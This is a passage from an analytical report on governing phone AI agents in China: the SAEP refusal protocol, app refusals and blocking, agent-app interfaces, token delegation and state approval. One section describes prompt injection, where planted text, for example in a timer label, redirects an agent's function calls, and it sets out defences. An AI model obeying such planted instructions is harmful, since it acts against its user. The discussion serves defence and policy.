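Competition law could also restrain the agent provider. Sacks reports proposals to treat agents themselves as gatekeepers, so that Doubao could not steer shoppers towards Douyin's store. If agents become the main way people reach other services, such limits will matter as much as the rules on what apps may refuse.

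### Asking the app only when the stakes are high

Many of the lawyers who reject dual authorization as a general rule make an exception for payments and other serious matters. The Fudan speakers agreed that these need an extra safeguard. For an ordinary search or taxi booking, the user's consent would be enough.

Proposals differ on whether the user or the app company should control the extra safeguard for high-risk actions. Liang said that platforms are entitled to restrict financial and major property transactions, which comes close to requiring the app's consent. Chi Cheng, a lawyer at King & Wood Mallesons, proposed that the user either perform such actions personally or confirm them separately, which would not require the app company's agreement. According to Sacks, Tsinghua University professor Chen Tianhao has similarly recommended that the assistant detect high-risk steps and return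 control to the user.

For payments, the app company should have to agree as well as the user, since a thief who controls the phone can also press "confirm". In August 2026 the Payment and Clearing Association introduced a self-regulatory pact on agents, and DoNews reports that work on a mandatory national standard has started.

The compromise would change less than it seems to, because most agents already leave payments to their users, in line with T/SIA065. The dispute is mainly about shopping and chat apps, and the compromise doesn't make clear how it would classify them. Reading a private chat can do serious harm even if no money moves, and a wrongly placed order may cost the user very little or a month's wages.

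At the seminar, Li Shigang, a Fudan law professor, responded to a Renmin University colleague's suggestion that statements an agent makes on its user's instructions should count as the user's own, except where public safety or major personal or property interests are at stake. Li said that people disagree widely about what counts as major, and that a vague exception would make transactions less certain. The same objection applies to a rule on app consent. A published list of actions, like the annexes to T/SIA065, would be cruder than a general test but much easier to follow.

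Chi offered a more flexible test for cases in between. A court would weigh the benefit to users, whether the agent provider had a less intrusive technical option, and the overall effect on competition. Getting around a barrier could then be lawful, but the user's wish wouldn't always justify it. This test would probably produce sensible judgments, but only after someone had sued, and agent providers need to know now whether their assistants may open a shopping app.

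ByteDance treats a company's silence as consent but honours an explicit refusal. Under SAEP, the protocol by which companies declare whether the Doubao assistant may operate their apps, they had 30 days to object before the assistant's access began to widen. By the end of that period on 14 October 2026, Alibaba and Tencent had refused access to their apps, according to 凤凰网's *豆包手机助手屏幕自动化协议公示期满，放开权限，阿里腾讯系App拒绝* (2026). Zhang doubts that silence can legally count as consent. If the law requires dual authorization, a company that never replied hasn't given its permission. If the user's consent is enough, ByteDance has given Alibaba and Tencent a veto that the law didn't require.

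## How apps declare that agents may not operate them

ByteDance released the consumer version of the Doubao phone assistant on 14 September 2026, along with a procedure for app companies that want to keep it out. The first phone to carry it, the NaviX Ultra from ZTE's Nubia brand, went on sale two days later. *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus* (Ma, 2026) reported that the function that operates other apps was still in beta. In ByteDance's example, a user asks for a car to the office, and the assistant confirms the address, picks a type of car and starts the order.

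Whether it may do so in a particular ride-hailing app depends on what the app's company has declared under SAEP. The Chinese name, 屏幕自动化操作声明协议, means roughly "screen automation declaration protocol", while English reports call it the Screen Automation Execution Protocol. The Doubao team used both names in its announcement, according to 李 (2026), in *151款第三方应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手*, so the difference isn't a reporter's mistranslation. "Declaration" is the better description, because app companies use SAEP to state what they allow.

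### What a company can declare

The developer of a third-party app can allow the assistant, refuse it, or allow it with limits. Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao* describes three levels:

- **App.** The developer opens or closes the whole app.
- **Page.** The developer closes certain pages and leaves the rest open.
- **Action.** The developer forbids certain operations. 证券时报's *豆包AI助手推出SAEP协议* gives the examples of editing content, publishing it, deleting it and claiming rewards. Screenshots and simulated input can have limits of their own, according to 凤凰网's *豆包手机助手推出GUI合作协议 支持第三方应用自主选择* (2026).

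A ride-hailing company could therefore let the assistant enter a destination and choose a car, but bar it from the page with the customer's saved bank cards and from posting reviews of drivers.

The developer can ask the Doubao team, by form or email, to configure the permissions. At the launch, 证券时报 reported that refusals would take effect immediately. A month later, Yicai Global reported that the team would respond within three working days. That could be a long wait for a company that has just discovered a fraud, and such a company would probably block the phone on its own in the meantime.

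中国宁波网's *腾讯、阿里、美团……155款应用拒绝了豆包手机* (2026) carries the fullest description of how the phone applies a declaration:

1. SAEP turns the developer's wishes into a policy that software can read.
2. Before an operation, the system checks which agent is asking.
3. A policy module combines the agent's identity, the system's basic security rules, the app's declaration and the user's authorization into one decision.
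4. The system enforces the decision at the functions the agent needs, so the limit doesn't rely only on the agent's restraint.
5. The system records who asked for what, on which page and when, which policy applied and what happened.

This would improve on the version Zou and colleagues tested, in which only ByteDance's own software seemed to stop the assistant from capturing protected screens. But the description comes from the Doubao team, and an app company can't easily check it from outside the phone.

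A refusal stops only the assistant from operating the app. The phone's owner can still install the app and use it by hand, as 界面新闻's *含DeepSeek、微信等，151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手* explains. During SAEP's first 30 days, the assistant could operate very few outside apps but could still answer questions about what was on the screen. A refusal may therefore leave a privacy gap, since it may not prevent the assistant from reading a chat when the owner asks about one.

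### What happens when a company says nothing

Silence at first meant no. For 30 days the assistant operated only system apps, ZTE's and ByteDance's own apps, and the few others whose developers had agreed. This applied to the older M153 as well. (Yicai Global calls these 30 days a public consultation, but "notice period" is closer to the Chinese term.)

Since the notice period ended on 14 October, a developer's silence has counted as consent. GeekPark's *第一款AI手机，被半个互联网“拒”了* (2026) reports that the assistant will start operating the remaining apps gradually, according to their level of risk. A developer can still refuse at any time.

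The practical argument for this default is the number of apps. Zheng Senwen, a senior engineer at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Software, told CCTV News (2026), in *AI手机一句话办事 为何被各大应用说“不”？*, that there are millions of phone apps and that a standard declaration lowers the cost of negotiating with their developers. If silence counted as refusal, the assistant would be shut out of most apps because their developers had not replied.

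But a company may be silent because it agrees, hasn't decided, or nobody there read the email. Large companies have lawyers who watch for such notices, but small developers often don't. GeekPark found that the car-control apps of BYD, Nio, Xpeng and Li Auto were missing from the first list of refusals, as were most large state banks and brokerages. Treating silence as permission is reasonable for a recipe app, but much less so for an app that can unlock a car. The group standard T/SIA065 says an agent should not unlock cars.

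ByteDance soon dropped the default for finance apps. By 22 October, it had restricted the assistant's operation of banking, trust, payment, online finance and lending apps, whether or not their developers had refused, according to 凤凰网's *豆包手机“拒绝清单”增至166款* (2026). The report attributes this to the high risks in finance and possibly to regulatory considerations. A similar rule for apps that control cars and door locks would remove the worst part of the remaining problem.

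### The refusal list

The Doubao team published its list of refusals on 14 October and added to it during the day. Press reports therefore give totals of 151, 153 and 155 for the same date. The shares hardly changed:

| Apps linked to | First count | Share of 151 | Final count | Share of 155 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 65 | 43.0% | 66 | 42.6% |
| Alibaba | 23 | 15.2% | 23 | 14.8% |
| Kuaishou (short videos) | 14 | 9.3% | 14 | 9.0% |
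| Meituan | 11 | 7.3% | 11 | 7.1% |
| Others | 38 | 25.2% | 41 | 26.5% |

Four groups of companies thus account for about three-quarters of the refusals. 新京报's *豆包手机公布拒绝操作应用清单* (2026) notes that the list describes the Tencent and Alibaba entries as "including but not limited to" the named apps, so the true number of refusals is probably higher. The 155 apps are a tiny fraction of those available, but they include the ones people in China use for chat, shopping, takeaway food and maps.

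The count reached 166 by 22 October. 凤凰网 found 22 new names since the first count of 151, including the video service Mango TV, the job site Zhaopin, the audio app Ximalaya and the robot vacuum maker Roborock. The total rose by only 15, probably because the team had merged the financial apps into a single entry. 凤凰网 mentions no company that had withdrawn a refusal. Because the merged entry covers a whole industry, the total no longer measures how many apps are closed to agents.

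It also counts Didi as new, although GeekPark had Didi on the 14 October list. Either way, ordering a car, which ByteDance itself used as an example, no longer works in Didi's app.

### Why they refused

The list gives no reasons. 吕 (2026), in *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列*, suggests several: the privacy of messages in social apps, mistaken or fake orders in shopping apps, stolen money in banking apps and cheating in games. The AI companies DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes the chatbot Kimi, compete directly with Doubao.

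According to GeekPark, platforms that depend on people opening their app and staying there tended to refuse, while those that mainly want completed orders tended to wait. The shopping company JD.com, for example, wasn't on the list. This commercial explanation fits the big platforms well, but not Ezviz, a maker of home security cameras with seven apps on the list. Ezviz has an obvious security reason to refuse, because its apps show the inside of people's homes.

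The breadth of Tencent's refusal is harder to explain by security concerns. SAEP would have let it close payment pages and private chats while leaving less sensitive functions open. Tencent refused access to nearly all its apps, including the music app Kugou, where an agent's mistakes would probably do little harm. It may doubt that the finer limits work, but so broad a refusal looks more like a company policy towards ByteDance than 66 separate judgments about risk.

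### Blocking the phone instead

App companies can also block an agent without declaring anything, as several did in December 2025. When an app's fraud controls detect a suspicious device or signs of automation, the app shows a warning, asks the user to prove they are human, or logs them out. Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance’s AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025) attributes the first Doubao phone's trouble to such controls.

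Blocking needs no cooperation from the agent provider, so it can also work against agents that ignore declarations. Unlike a declaration, though, it often harms the phone's owner. A forced logout, for example, also stops the owner from using the app by hand.

From the evening of 24 September, Tencent's game Honor of Kings showed NaviX Ultra owners who signed in a warning about an abnormal device environment and logged them out. GeekPark reports that some received short bans for using third-party tools. The Doubao team apologized the next day but said that the assistant had done nothing in the game. The team was in contact with Tencent but hadn't received a clear answer. On 15 October, Yicai Global still described the cause as unconfirmed.

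GeekPark mentions, without giving details, later press tests in which the phone triggered the game's controls even with screen automation turned off. If so, the game was probably reacting to the phone or its software rather than to anything the assistant did. Tencent's caution is understandable, since a phone that can inject taps could be used to cheat, and the game may be unable to detect whether that ability is in use. Tencent's rules forbid using unauthorized third-party software, plug-ins or systems in its games. But an assistant that is merely installed isn't obviously being used in the game, so banning a player for having one seems harsh.

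SAEP couldn't have prevented this. The incident happened during the notice period, when the assistant was already supposed to leave the game alone, so an explicit refusal would have added nothing. Zheng argues that SAEP addresses how apps' controls tend to mistake authorized agents for malicious cheating tools. That seems too optimistic. SAEP lets an app company state its wishes to the assistant, but in the published description the phone's system, not the app, verifies the agent, so the app company still can't tell whose tap it has received.

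### The comparison with robots.txt

CCTV News compares SAEP to robots.txt, a text file in which a website lists the pages that should not be fetched by crawlers, the programs that search engines and others use to collect web pages. It says early search engines alarmed website owners by copying their pages, and robots.txt resolved the conflict and became a standard followed by the whole industry.

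In 1994 the software engineer Martijn Koster proposed robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages to skip. It worked with the large search engines because both sides gained from it. Search engines brought websites visitors, so most sites wanted to be crawled, and the search companies lost little by skipping the pages that owners wanted left alone. Owners could also check their server logs to see whether a crawler had obeyed.

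However, robots.txt is only a request. The Internet Engineering Task Force published it as a proposed standard in 2022 and warned that its rules are not a form of access authorization. Crawler operators with less reputation to protect have always been able to ignore it. Publishers also had less reason to allow crawling once AI companies began collecting pages for chatbots, which can answer a question without sending the reader to the website. Many then refused those crawlers, and some accused AI companies of fetching their pages anyway.

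SAEP resembles robots.txt in that a company states its limits in a form that software can read, and silence eventually counts as permission. It could be stricter in practice, because the phone's system is supposed to block a forbidden operation before it happens. In other ways the likeness is weak:

- A website publishes one robots.txt file for every crawler. A SAEP declaration goes to the Doubao team and binds only its assistant, so a company that also objects to Xiaomi's or Honor's agent has to tell them separately.
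- A website owner can often recognize a crawler in the logs. An app company can't reliably recognize an injected tap, and SAEP's records are made on the phone, so a violation would be harder to discover.
- Crawlers mostly read public pages. A phone agent acts inside its user's account, where a mistake can send a message or place an order.

The incentives also resemble those of the chatbot era more than those of early search. An assistant may bring a shopping app an order, but it also threatens the app's advertising income. The large platforms therefore had little reason to accept ByteDance's protocol, however well it was designed.

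### No outside enforcer

ByteDance wrote SAEP, runs the assistant that must obey it, and keeps the refusal list. It can also change the rules, as it did for finance, and it supports its own apps by default. No regulator or independent body checks that the assistant respects a refusal or that the published list is complete.

An app company that suspects a violation can block the phone or go to court, where ByteDance's public promise could be used against it. ByteDance also has a commercial reason to keep the promise, since the NaviX Ultra would be hard to sell if more apps stopped working on it altogether. These pressures protect Tencent much better than a small developer, because few buyers would miss a small developer's app.

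Users have even less say. If Meituan refuses agents, its customers can't override the refusal for their own accounts, and they aren't told whether the reason was security or competition. A neutral body could keep one register for all agents, inspect the phones' records and ask dominant platforms to justify blanket refusals. Zheng told CCTV News that a company's initiative needs guidance from the authorities before it can become an industry standard.

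## Standard interfaces between agents and apps

With SAEP, a company limits what an agent may do on its app's screen. With an agent-app interface, the agent doesn't use the screen at all. A ride-hailing company, for example, could publish functions for quoting a fare and booking a car and leave out everything else.

### One call, step by step

AppFunctions is Google's agent-app interface for Android. Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* and Google's *android.app.appfunctions* describe how it works. For a ride, a call would go roughly like this:

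1. **The app publishes a function.** The developer writes a function called, say, "book ride", with a description in ordinary language and a list of inputs, such as the pickup point and destination. Android adds it to an index on the phone.
2. **The agent finds it.** When the user asks for a car, the agent searches the index, reads the description and checks that the function is switched on.
3. **Android checks the agent.** The agent needs a permission called EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS. It must also count as a valid agent, a check that MingWei (2025), in *Update AppSearch visibility for EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS permission*, ties to a list of allowed agents.
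4. **The agent makes the call.** It fills in the inputs, and Android passes the request to the app.
5. **The app acts.** The company's own code books the car and returns the details, or an error that explains what went wrong.
6. **Android keeps a record.** Android's code includes a history of agents' access to apps, according to the developer utzcoz (2026). In a copy of the code kept by the e Foundation, an entry in the history can link back to the user's original request.

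An agent that books a car through a standard interface gets a definite answer about whether the booking went through, so it has less reason than an agent that reads the screen to try again and order a second car.

### What an app company or regulator gains

An interface lets someone, though not necessarily the app company, identify the agent, limit what it does and withdraw its access.

Android can identify the agent that is calling an app. It used to give the app the agent's name and signing certificate, but from Android 17, Google withholds both. Google had already advised developers to treat all callers alike so that users get predictable results. Withholding the agent's identity makes it harder for a ride-hailing company to quote higher fares to a competitor's agent. But it also prevents a bank from setting a lower transfer limit for an agent it distrusts, and from logging which agent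 made a transfer. A company that runs its interface on its own servers can avoid this problem by requiring each agent provider to register.

The app company decides what an agent can do by choosing which functions to publish. It could also restrict a function, for example by refusing any booking above a certain fare. A regulator could read the list of functions, decide which ones need the user's confirmation, and test each one with trial requests. Screen automation has no such list, since the agent can tap anything the user can.

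Standard interfaces also make withdrawing an agent's access less disruptive. *Add app function access internal service* (Myren, 2025) added a part of Android that stores access separately for each pair of agent and app. The phone could therefore cut off one agent from a banking app without affecting other agents or the owner. The bank can switch off a function only for all agents at once, but even that is less disruptive than logging customers out, as WeChat did in December 2025.

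Standard interfaces don't stop prompt injection. Apple's *Secure your app* explains that planted text can change which function an agent calls or the inputs it provides, so a message meant for the user's mother could go to an attacker. Even a kitchen timer can be dangerous, because an attacker may get the agent to write an instruction into the timer's label. If the user later asks for a list of timers, the agent will read that instruction.

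Apple's main defense is a check outside the language model. Before an action runs, the system assesses its risk from the action's built-in rating and the current circumstances, and asks the user to confirm if the risk is high. Some actions also require the user to unlock the phone. Developers can make the unlocking rule for Apple's predefined actions stricter but can't relax it. This is a stronger safeguard than Gemini's pause before payment during screen automation, which Android doesn't appear to enforce.

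### AppFunctions and App Intents

Five systems are most relevant to system-level agents:

| System | What it standardizes | Who may make the calls | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppFunctions | Functions that Android apps offer on the phone | System assistants that Android authorizes | Developer preview with Gemini |
| App Intents | Actions and content that apps offer to Apple's systems | Siri and other Apple features | Long established; custom actions for the new Siri in testing |
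| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | How a program describes its tools to agents and runs them | Any agent that the tool's operator admits | Widely used |
| Agent2Agent (A2A) | How one agent gives a task to another | Any agent that the receiving agent's operator admits | Published as an open standard |
| Agent Interconnection Protocol (AIP) | Connections between agents | Not specified in the government's policy | Promoted by the Chinese government |

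AppFunctions works on Android 16 and later. In May 2026, only trusted testers could connect their functions to Gemini, according to Google. By November, developers could apply to join a preview. Until Google publishes a connected app, however, only testers its developer has listed can use the app with Gemini. One integration already available to the public lets owners of Samsung's Galaxy S26 ask Gemini for specific photos, such as pictures of their cat. Gemini calls a function in Samsung's photo app and shows the results without opening the app, according to McCullough. Gemini can also use functions in calendar, notes and task apps on phones from several manufacturers.

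Apple's App Intents represents content, such as a contact, as an "entity" and an action, such as sending a message, as an "intent". For common actions, Apple defines a fixed form called a schema, which specifies the inputs. Apple's *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas* gives the example "Send a message to Glow". Siri identifies which contact the user means and fills in the recipient and the text, and then the app sends the message.

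A developer who adopts Apple's schema for sending messages must also adopt the one for drafting them, or the app won't build. Siri needs the draft when it has to ask the user for confirmation. Apple can make a safeguard a condition of using the interface, which is more reliable than asking each developer to remember it.

Fixed schemas exclude apps that do something unusual. In June 2026, the new Siri could carry out only actions that matched a schema. In *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27*, a discussion started by zulfishah, a developer pointed out that Apple's own sample app for hikers didn't fit any category. On 3 November, Apple began letting developers test custom actions from any app, including reservations and orders. Tsai (2026), in *Siri AI Open to “All” Developers*, quotes a journalist's example of a passenger who says "change the ride address" during a ride, without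 naming the app.

Users in China and the European Union may have to wait longer to benefit from these changes. In June, the newsletter codemeetai (2026) reported in *Apple's Worldwide Developers Conference 2026* that developers there would get the tools, but consumers wouldn't get the new Siri features at launch. One developer Tsai quotes still saw no prospect of using them on an iPhone in the EU in November.

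Google and Apple let outside developers publish functions but tightly control who can call them. An ordinary Android app can call only its own functions. When a developer asked in June whether an app could itself direct other apps' actions, Apple (2026) pointed to its own "system orchestrator". Its engineers cited privacy and said that content an app adds to the phone's search index is available only to the system. Privacy is a good reason to control access to the index, but it doesn't explain why a user couldn't let a competitor's agent call a single booking function.

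### MCP, agent-to-agent protocols and AIP

The AI company Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. A company runs an MCP server, a program that offers tools, each with a name, a description and a list of inputs. An agent requests the list of tools and calls the one it needs. Google describes AppFunctions as the mobile equivalent, except that the functions run inside an app on the phone. In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, which looks after many open-source projects, so the protocol's future no longer depends on one AI company.

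MCP standardizes the form of a call but not its meaning. Two taxi companies can publish booking tools with different names and inputs, and the agent's language model has to work out from the descriptions how to use each one. This flexibility suits unusual apps, but it makes regulation harder. A single rule about sending messages could cover every app that uses Apple's schema for that action, whereas with MCP a regulator would first have to find out which tools send messages.

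In an agent-to-agent protocol, the user's agent gives the task to another agent. Google introduced the best-known one, Agent2Agent, in 2025. Each agent publishes a "card" that describes its skills and how other agents can sign in. The phone's agent could ask the ride-hailing company's agent for a car and leave the details to it. The company would keep more control than if it published a function for the phone's agent to call, because its own agent could ask questions or refuse. But the company's agent would then be acting for the user, and it would need proof of what the user had allowed.

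China's Agent Interconnection Protocol (AIP) also seems to be mainly about connections between agents. The government's May 2026 Implementation Opinions, which Sinocism translated, promote it as a key standard for agent interconnection but don't explain how it works. They separately call for standards on how agents interface with software tools and application services. This suggests that AIP alone won't give agents a common way to book a taxi or a table. Even with a complete technical standard, Meituan could still choose not to publish a booking function.

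### Passing limited authority from one agent to another

Many websites use a standard called OAuth to let one service access a user's account on another without needing the password. The user approves the request, and the service that holds the account issues a token, a digital pass that allows only certain actions and can expire. If an agent divides a job among several other agents, each needs authority too. Tokens that look reasonable individually can together allow more than the user intended.

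Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth2.0 Extension for Multi-AI Agent Collaboration*, propose a limit on the total. The researchers work for Huawei and submitted the draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force. In their design, a leading agent splits the job into tasks and chooses a sub-agent for each. Suppose a user asks for a restaurant table and a taxi to get there:

1. The user authorizes the job.
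2. The leading agent asks an authorization server for one group token and a member token for each sub-agent.
3. The group token limits the whole job. It specifies which resources the agents may use, which kinds of service and operation are allowed, and how many times they may access them.
4. The restaurant agent and the taxi agent present their own member tokens to the companies' servers.
5. When the table is booked, the leading agent can ask the server to revoke the restaurant agent's token while the taxi agent continues.

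The limits can be written as

R_i ⊆ R_G for every sub-agent i, and n_1 + n_2 + … ≤ n_G

where R_G is the set of resources open to the group, R_i is the set open to one sub-agent, and the n's are the corresponding maximum numbers of accesses. Similar limits apply to services and operations. If the group may make ten calls, the restaurant agent and the taxi agent can't make ten each. An attacker who takes over the taxi agent gets only the taxi agent's share.

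One weak point in the proposal is the leading agent, which interprets the request and decides what to ask for. If planted text misleads it before it requests the tokens, the server may issue valid tokens for the wrong job. Even with a correctly limited token, an agent could order a taxi to the wrong address. The user would still need to confirm serious actions, and should preferably be able to revoke the group token without going through the leading agent. The draft shows where the work is heading rather than what phones do now. It is experimental and expires on 31 December 2026 unless someone renews or replaces it.

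### Who writes the standards in China

Telecom operators, internet platforms and phone makers are all trying to shape China's agent standards. Sacks describes a struggle between state-owned operators, such as China Mobile and China Telecom, and private companies, such as Alibaba Cloud and Tencent Cloud. Both groups sell cloud services, but the operators hold data on their customers' locations, call patterns and network use, while the platforms hold data on people's preferences, social contacts and purchases.

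The dispute is partly about who will control agents' access to apps. If calls go through the phone's operating system, the phone maker can decide which agents to admit, as Google and Apple do, and if they go through a large app, its owner can. A standard for checking agents' identities over the network could give network operators a role, although Sacks doesn't say that they have proposed such a standard.

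Alipay has built an entry point called Zhixiabao that lets agents reach food delivery, financial and other services in its mini-programs. This opens many services at once but makes Alipay the gatekeeper for merchants that might otherwise deal with agents directly. Tencent appears more guarded. In the weeks before the Doubao phone's release, WeChat users reported that Tencent may have blocked Huawei's assistant from starting calls.

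Phone makers want agents to work across apps, but each has its own system software and assistant, so a developer that supports Xiaomi's method may have to do the work again for Honor. A common interface would remove much of this duplication, but a phone maker with a popular assistant might prefer developers to build for its own system first.

Some of this competition has moved abroad. China Mobile has submitted its proposed security tests for agents to the Internet Engineering Task Force as a draft, and Huawei has done the same with its OAuth extension. Anyone can submit a draft, so the submissions don't show that other companies have accepted the ideas.

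According to 马, experts at the Global Times forum in February 2026 recommended developing national standards for agent communication and having operating-system makers, phone makers and app developers jointly build a lightweight support layer. They also wanted dual authorization, which would suit the large apps. The government's backing for AIP is a step towards a national standard, but it doesn't settle who will control access to the apps.

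Alibaba's Gaode and ByteDance's office software Feishu both supported MCP by March 2026, so the large platforms don't oppose interfaces in principle. They seem more willing to open services people use to complete tasks than services that earn money from browsing.

### Whether interfaces give apps too much control

The main objection to relying on interfaces is that an app company may make very few functions available through them. Interfaces make refusal easier to manage, but they don't give the company a reason to cooperate. With Apple's general search schema, for example, a user could ask Siri to order a bicycle from a shopping app, and Siri would open the app's search page, where the user would continue by hand. The shop could then say that it works with Siri and still show the customer all its ads.

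A company that does open its functions may favor its partners. *Now you can connect even more of your favorite apps and services* (Lowe, 2026) announced Gemini connections in August 2026 for companies such as Ticketmaster and, in the United Kingdom, the restaurant-booking service OpenTable. A smaller company may not know how to join them. One software vendor asked Google whether a public program existed, in a forum post titled *How can third-party software vendors integrate with Gemini Spark "Other apps"*. Google now offers a route for Android apps through a developer preview, but developers have to apply.

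Agent providers can also be left out. Android Authority notes that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly reach apps through browsers and individual integrations because they lack Google's access to the operating system. MCP is better in this respect because it isn't limited to the phone maker's own agent. But an app company that runs an MCP server can still refuse a competitor's agent. Published admission criteria and a duty to give reasons for refusals would help with both problems.

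Negotiation is also slow. If six phone makers' agents each needed a separate connection to 1,000 apps, the companies would have to build 6,000 connections. With a common standard, each agent and each app would need only one implementation, or 1,006 in total. This reduction is the best argument for standardization, but it applies only to the technical work. Even with a standard format for booking a taxi, the agent provider and the ride-hailing company would still have to agree on what the provider pays and who handles complaints, and the ride-hailing company might not want the business.

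Small apps may be left out because their developers lack the time or don't expect enough extra customers. Google tries to reduce the work with a coding aid that suggests which features to expose and writes much of the code. This should help a small restaurant app with a single booking function, but not much if Gemini's users never see the restaurant because a better-known booking service comes first.

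Screen automation can fill many of these gaps. Google presents it as a fallback for apps that have no dedicated interface, and Alipay's A Bao already combines dedicated interfaces with screen automation. Wu Tongning told the Global Times forum that Chinese companies generally pursue both, while the main American companies made less use of screen automation on phones. That difference narrowed later the same month, when Google announced screen automation for Gemini.

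Wu thought that neither method could support China's agents on its own in the long run. That seems right while so few apps publish functions, but letting agents fall back on the screen without conditions would undermine the interface. If a bank publishes a function for checking a balance and deliberately leaves out transfers, an agent that makes a transfer through the screen bypasses the bank's limit. The agent should treat that deliberate omission differently from the lack of functions in a recipe app that has never published any.

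App companies could make the difference clear by combining published functions with refusals like those in SAEP. An agent would then use a published function where one exists, and otherwise use the screen only for actions the company hasn't refused. Companies would have a reason to build good interfaces, because these would keep agents off their screens, though a dominant company could still refuse everything.

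## Registration and market approval in China

A phone with a built-in agent goes through two state procedures before it goes on sale in China. The company behind the agent files its generative AI service with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The phone maker then applies to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology for a network access license, which every phone needs.

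The state designed the filing for chatbots and the license for telephones before system-level agents existed, so neither procedure addressed whether the developers of apps such as WeChat or Taobao had agreed to give an agent access. The first phones to complete both steps went on sale in September 2026. On 6 November the industry ministry published a notice that adds checks on agents to the license and forbids agents from forcibly accessing apps whose developers have not declared consent.

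### The Implementation Opinions of May 2026

The broadest official document on agents is a policy paper called the Implementation Opinions. The internet regulator, the industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency) jointly issued it on 8 May 2026. It covers technical foundations, safety, 19 uses for agents and support for the industry, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026).

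The regulators had phones in mind. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official listed phone assistants first among the agents now spreading. The official blamed agents' autonomy and high permissions for privacy leaks, unauthorized actions and loss of control.

The Opinions sort decisions into three tiers: those only the user may make, those the agent may make with the user's authorization, and those the agent may make alone. The user keeps the right to know and the final say, and the agent may not go beyond its authorization. This account comes from *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, a summary of Caixin's reporting.

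The summary doesn't list which actions belong in each tier. For a taxi ride, one plausible way to sort them is that the user could decide on payment, the agent could book the ride with authorization, and the agent could choose between two similar cars on its own. The annexes to the voluntary standard T/SIA065 are more useful to a developer because they name particular actions.

On the other matters that concern a phone agent, the Opinions mostly set directions:

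- **Permissions.** The limit is what the user has authorized. The three tiers divide decisions between the user and the agent and give the app company no part.
- **Registration.** The agencies are exploring a registration platform for agents. That is a plan, and it obliges nobody to register.
- **Testing.** The agencies want standards for quality assessment, security and certification, as well as tools that detect and block an agent's improper behavior and help systems recover from it. According to Sinocism's translation, they support mandatory standards in healthcare, transportation, media and public security. Phones are not on that list, though a mandatory healthcare standard might reach an agent that books hospital appointments.
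- **Misconduct.** The agencies encourage self-regulation and credit ratings, with disciplinary action for deceptive inducement, false advertising and hiding defects. Neither Xinhua nor the summary of Caixin's reporting mentions recalls.

The Opinions don't directly bind agent providers. Their opening paragraph states that their purpose is to carry out the "AI+" action, a State Council policy, and cites no statute. Under China's Administrative Penalty Law, only laws, regulations and formal ministry rules can create fines, so the Opinions, as a policy paper, can't create them.

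The Opinions still matter to organizations that take direction from the state. Wang Xinrui, a lawyer at Shihui Partners, described them as a supporting document aimed at governments, public institutions, state-owned enterprises and major platform companies, which now have rules for pilots, testing and rollout. A state-owned bank will probably follow the Opinions even if no court would enforce them. A small agent developer can wait to comply until one of the three agencies turns a passage into a requirement, as the industry ministry did in November.

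Some commentaries state that the Opinions became enforceable on 15 July 2026. This looks like a mix-up with the interim measures on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, which took effect that day. Xinhua gives no effective date for the Opinions.

Their mild tone also reflects the state's wish for agents to be widely adopted. The State Council wants more than 70% of potential users to have adopted new-generation devices, agents and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. These targets give regulators little reason to make approval very hard.

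### Filing the AI service

Article 17 of China's interim measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from any provider whose service can shape public opinion or mobilize people. Regulators apply this requirement to most chatbots open to the public. A phone assistant therefore needs a filing because it converses with the public, whether or not it can also tap buttons in users' apps.

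The provider first tests its own model and writes up the results. It sends this assessment to the internet regulator's provincial office, with information about its training data, its user agreement, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. The provincial office reviews the documents, tries out the service and passes the case to the national regulator.

The tests cover 31 risks in five groups, listed in technical requirements that the national cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024. The risks include political content, discrimination, commercial violations and infringement of other people's rights. The provider draws at least 1,000 questions at random from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. A national standard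 with similar requirements took effect in November 2025.

These tests cover what the model writes. An assistant could pass all of them and still obey an instruction hidden in an email, because the tests don't include opening emails. The filing also doesn't cover the assistant's Android permissions.

The regulator has 30 working days to complete an algorithm filing once the papers are in order. The security assessment has no such limit and usually takes several months. A company that builds its product on a model someone else has already filed can normally use local registration, which is a lighter procedure.

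Officials announced the filing of seven on-device AI services on 15 July 2026 and three more on 23 September. An on-device service runs at least partly on the phone, so its provider can't rely entirely on filters on its own servers. Beijing alone had 259 filed models and 195 registered products by October, including models that run on phones, according to *十条举措让智能体更“能干”* (孙, 2026). The phone assistants of Xiaomi, Samsung and Doubao were among the services filed there. Samsung's filing shows that a foreign phone maker can complete the procedure.

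### The network access license

Under the Telecommunications Regulations of 2000, a phone without the license may not connect to public networks or be sold. The maker submits details of the company and the product, with a report from a laboratory that the ministry recognizes, and the ministry has 60 days to decide. Sellers of unlicensed phones risk fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, but a large manufacturer would lose far more if it couldn't sell the phone.

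| | Filing of the AI service | Network access license |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies | The provider of the AI service | The phone maker |
| Who decides | The internet regulator | The industry ministry |
| Main legal basis | Interim measures on generative AI, 2023 | Telecommunications Regulations, 2000 |
| What the applicant submits | Security assessment, data information, user agreement, keywords, test questions | Company and product details, laboratory report |
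| What the tests mainly cover | The model's answers and training data | The phone's radio, network functions and security; checks on the agent under the November notice |
| Time | Usually several months | Up to 60 days for the ministry's decision |

The Nubia NaviX Ultra was the first phone to complete both steps, around 1 September 2026, and four more phones received licenses on 29 September. All five approvals came before the ministry published its requirements for agents. A license from September is therefore weak evidence that anyone tested how the agent behaves inside a shopping app, although the ministry may have examined the agents more closely than its published rules required.

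### What the November notice adds to the license

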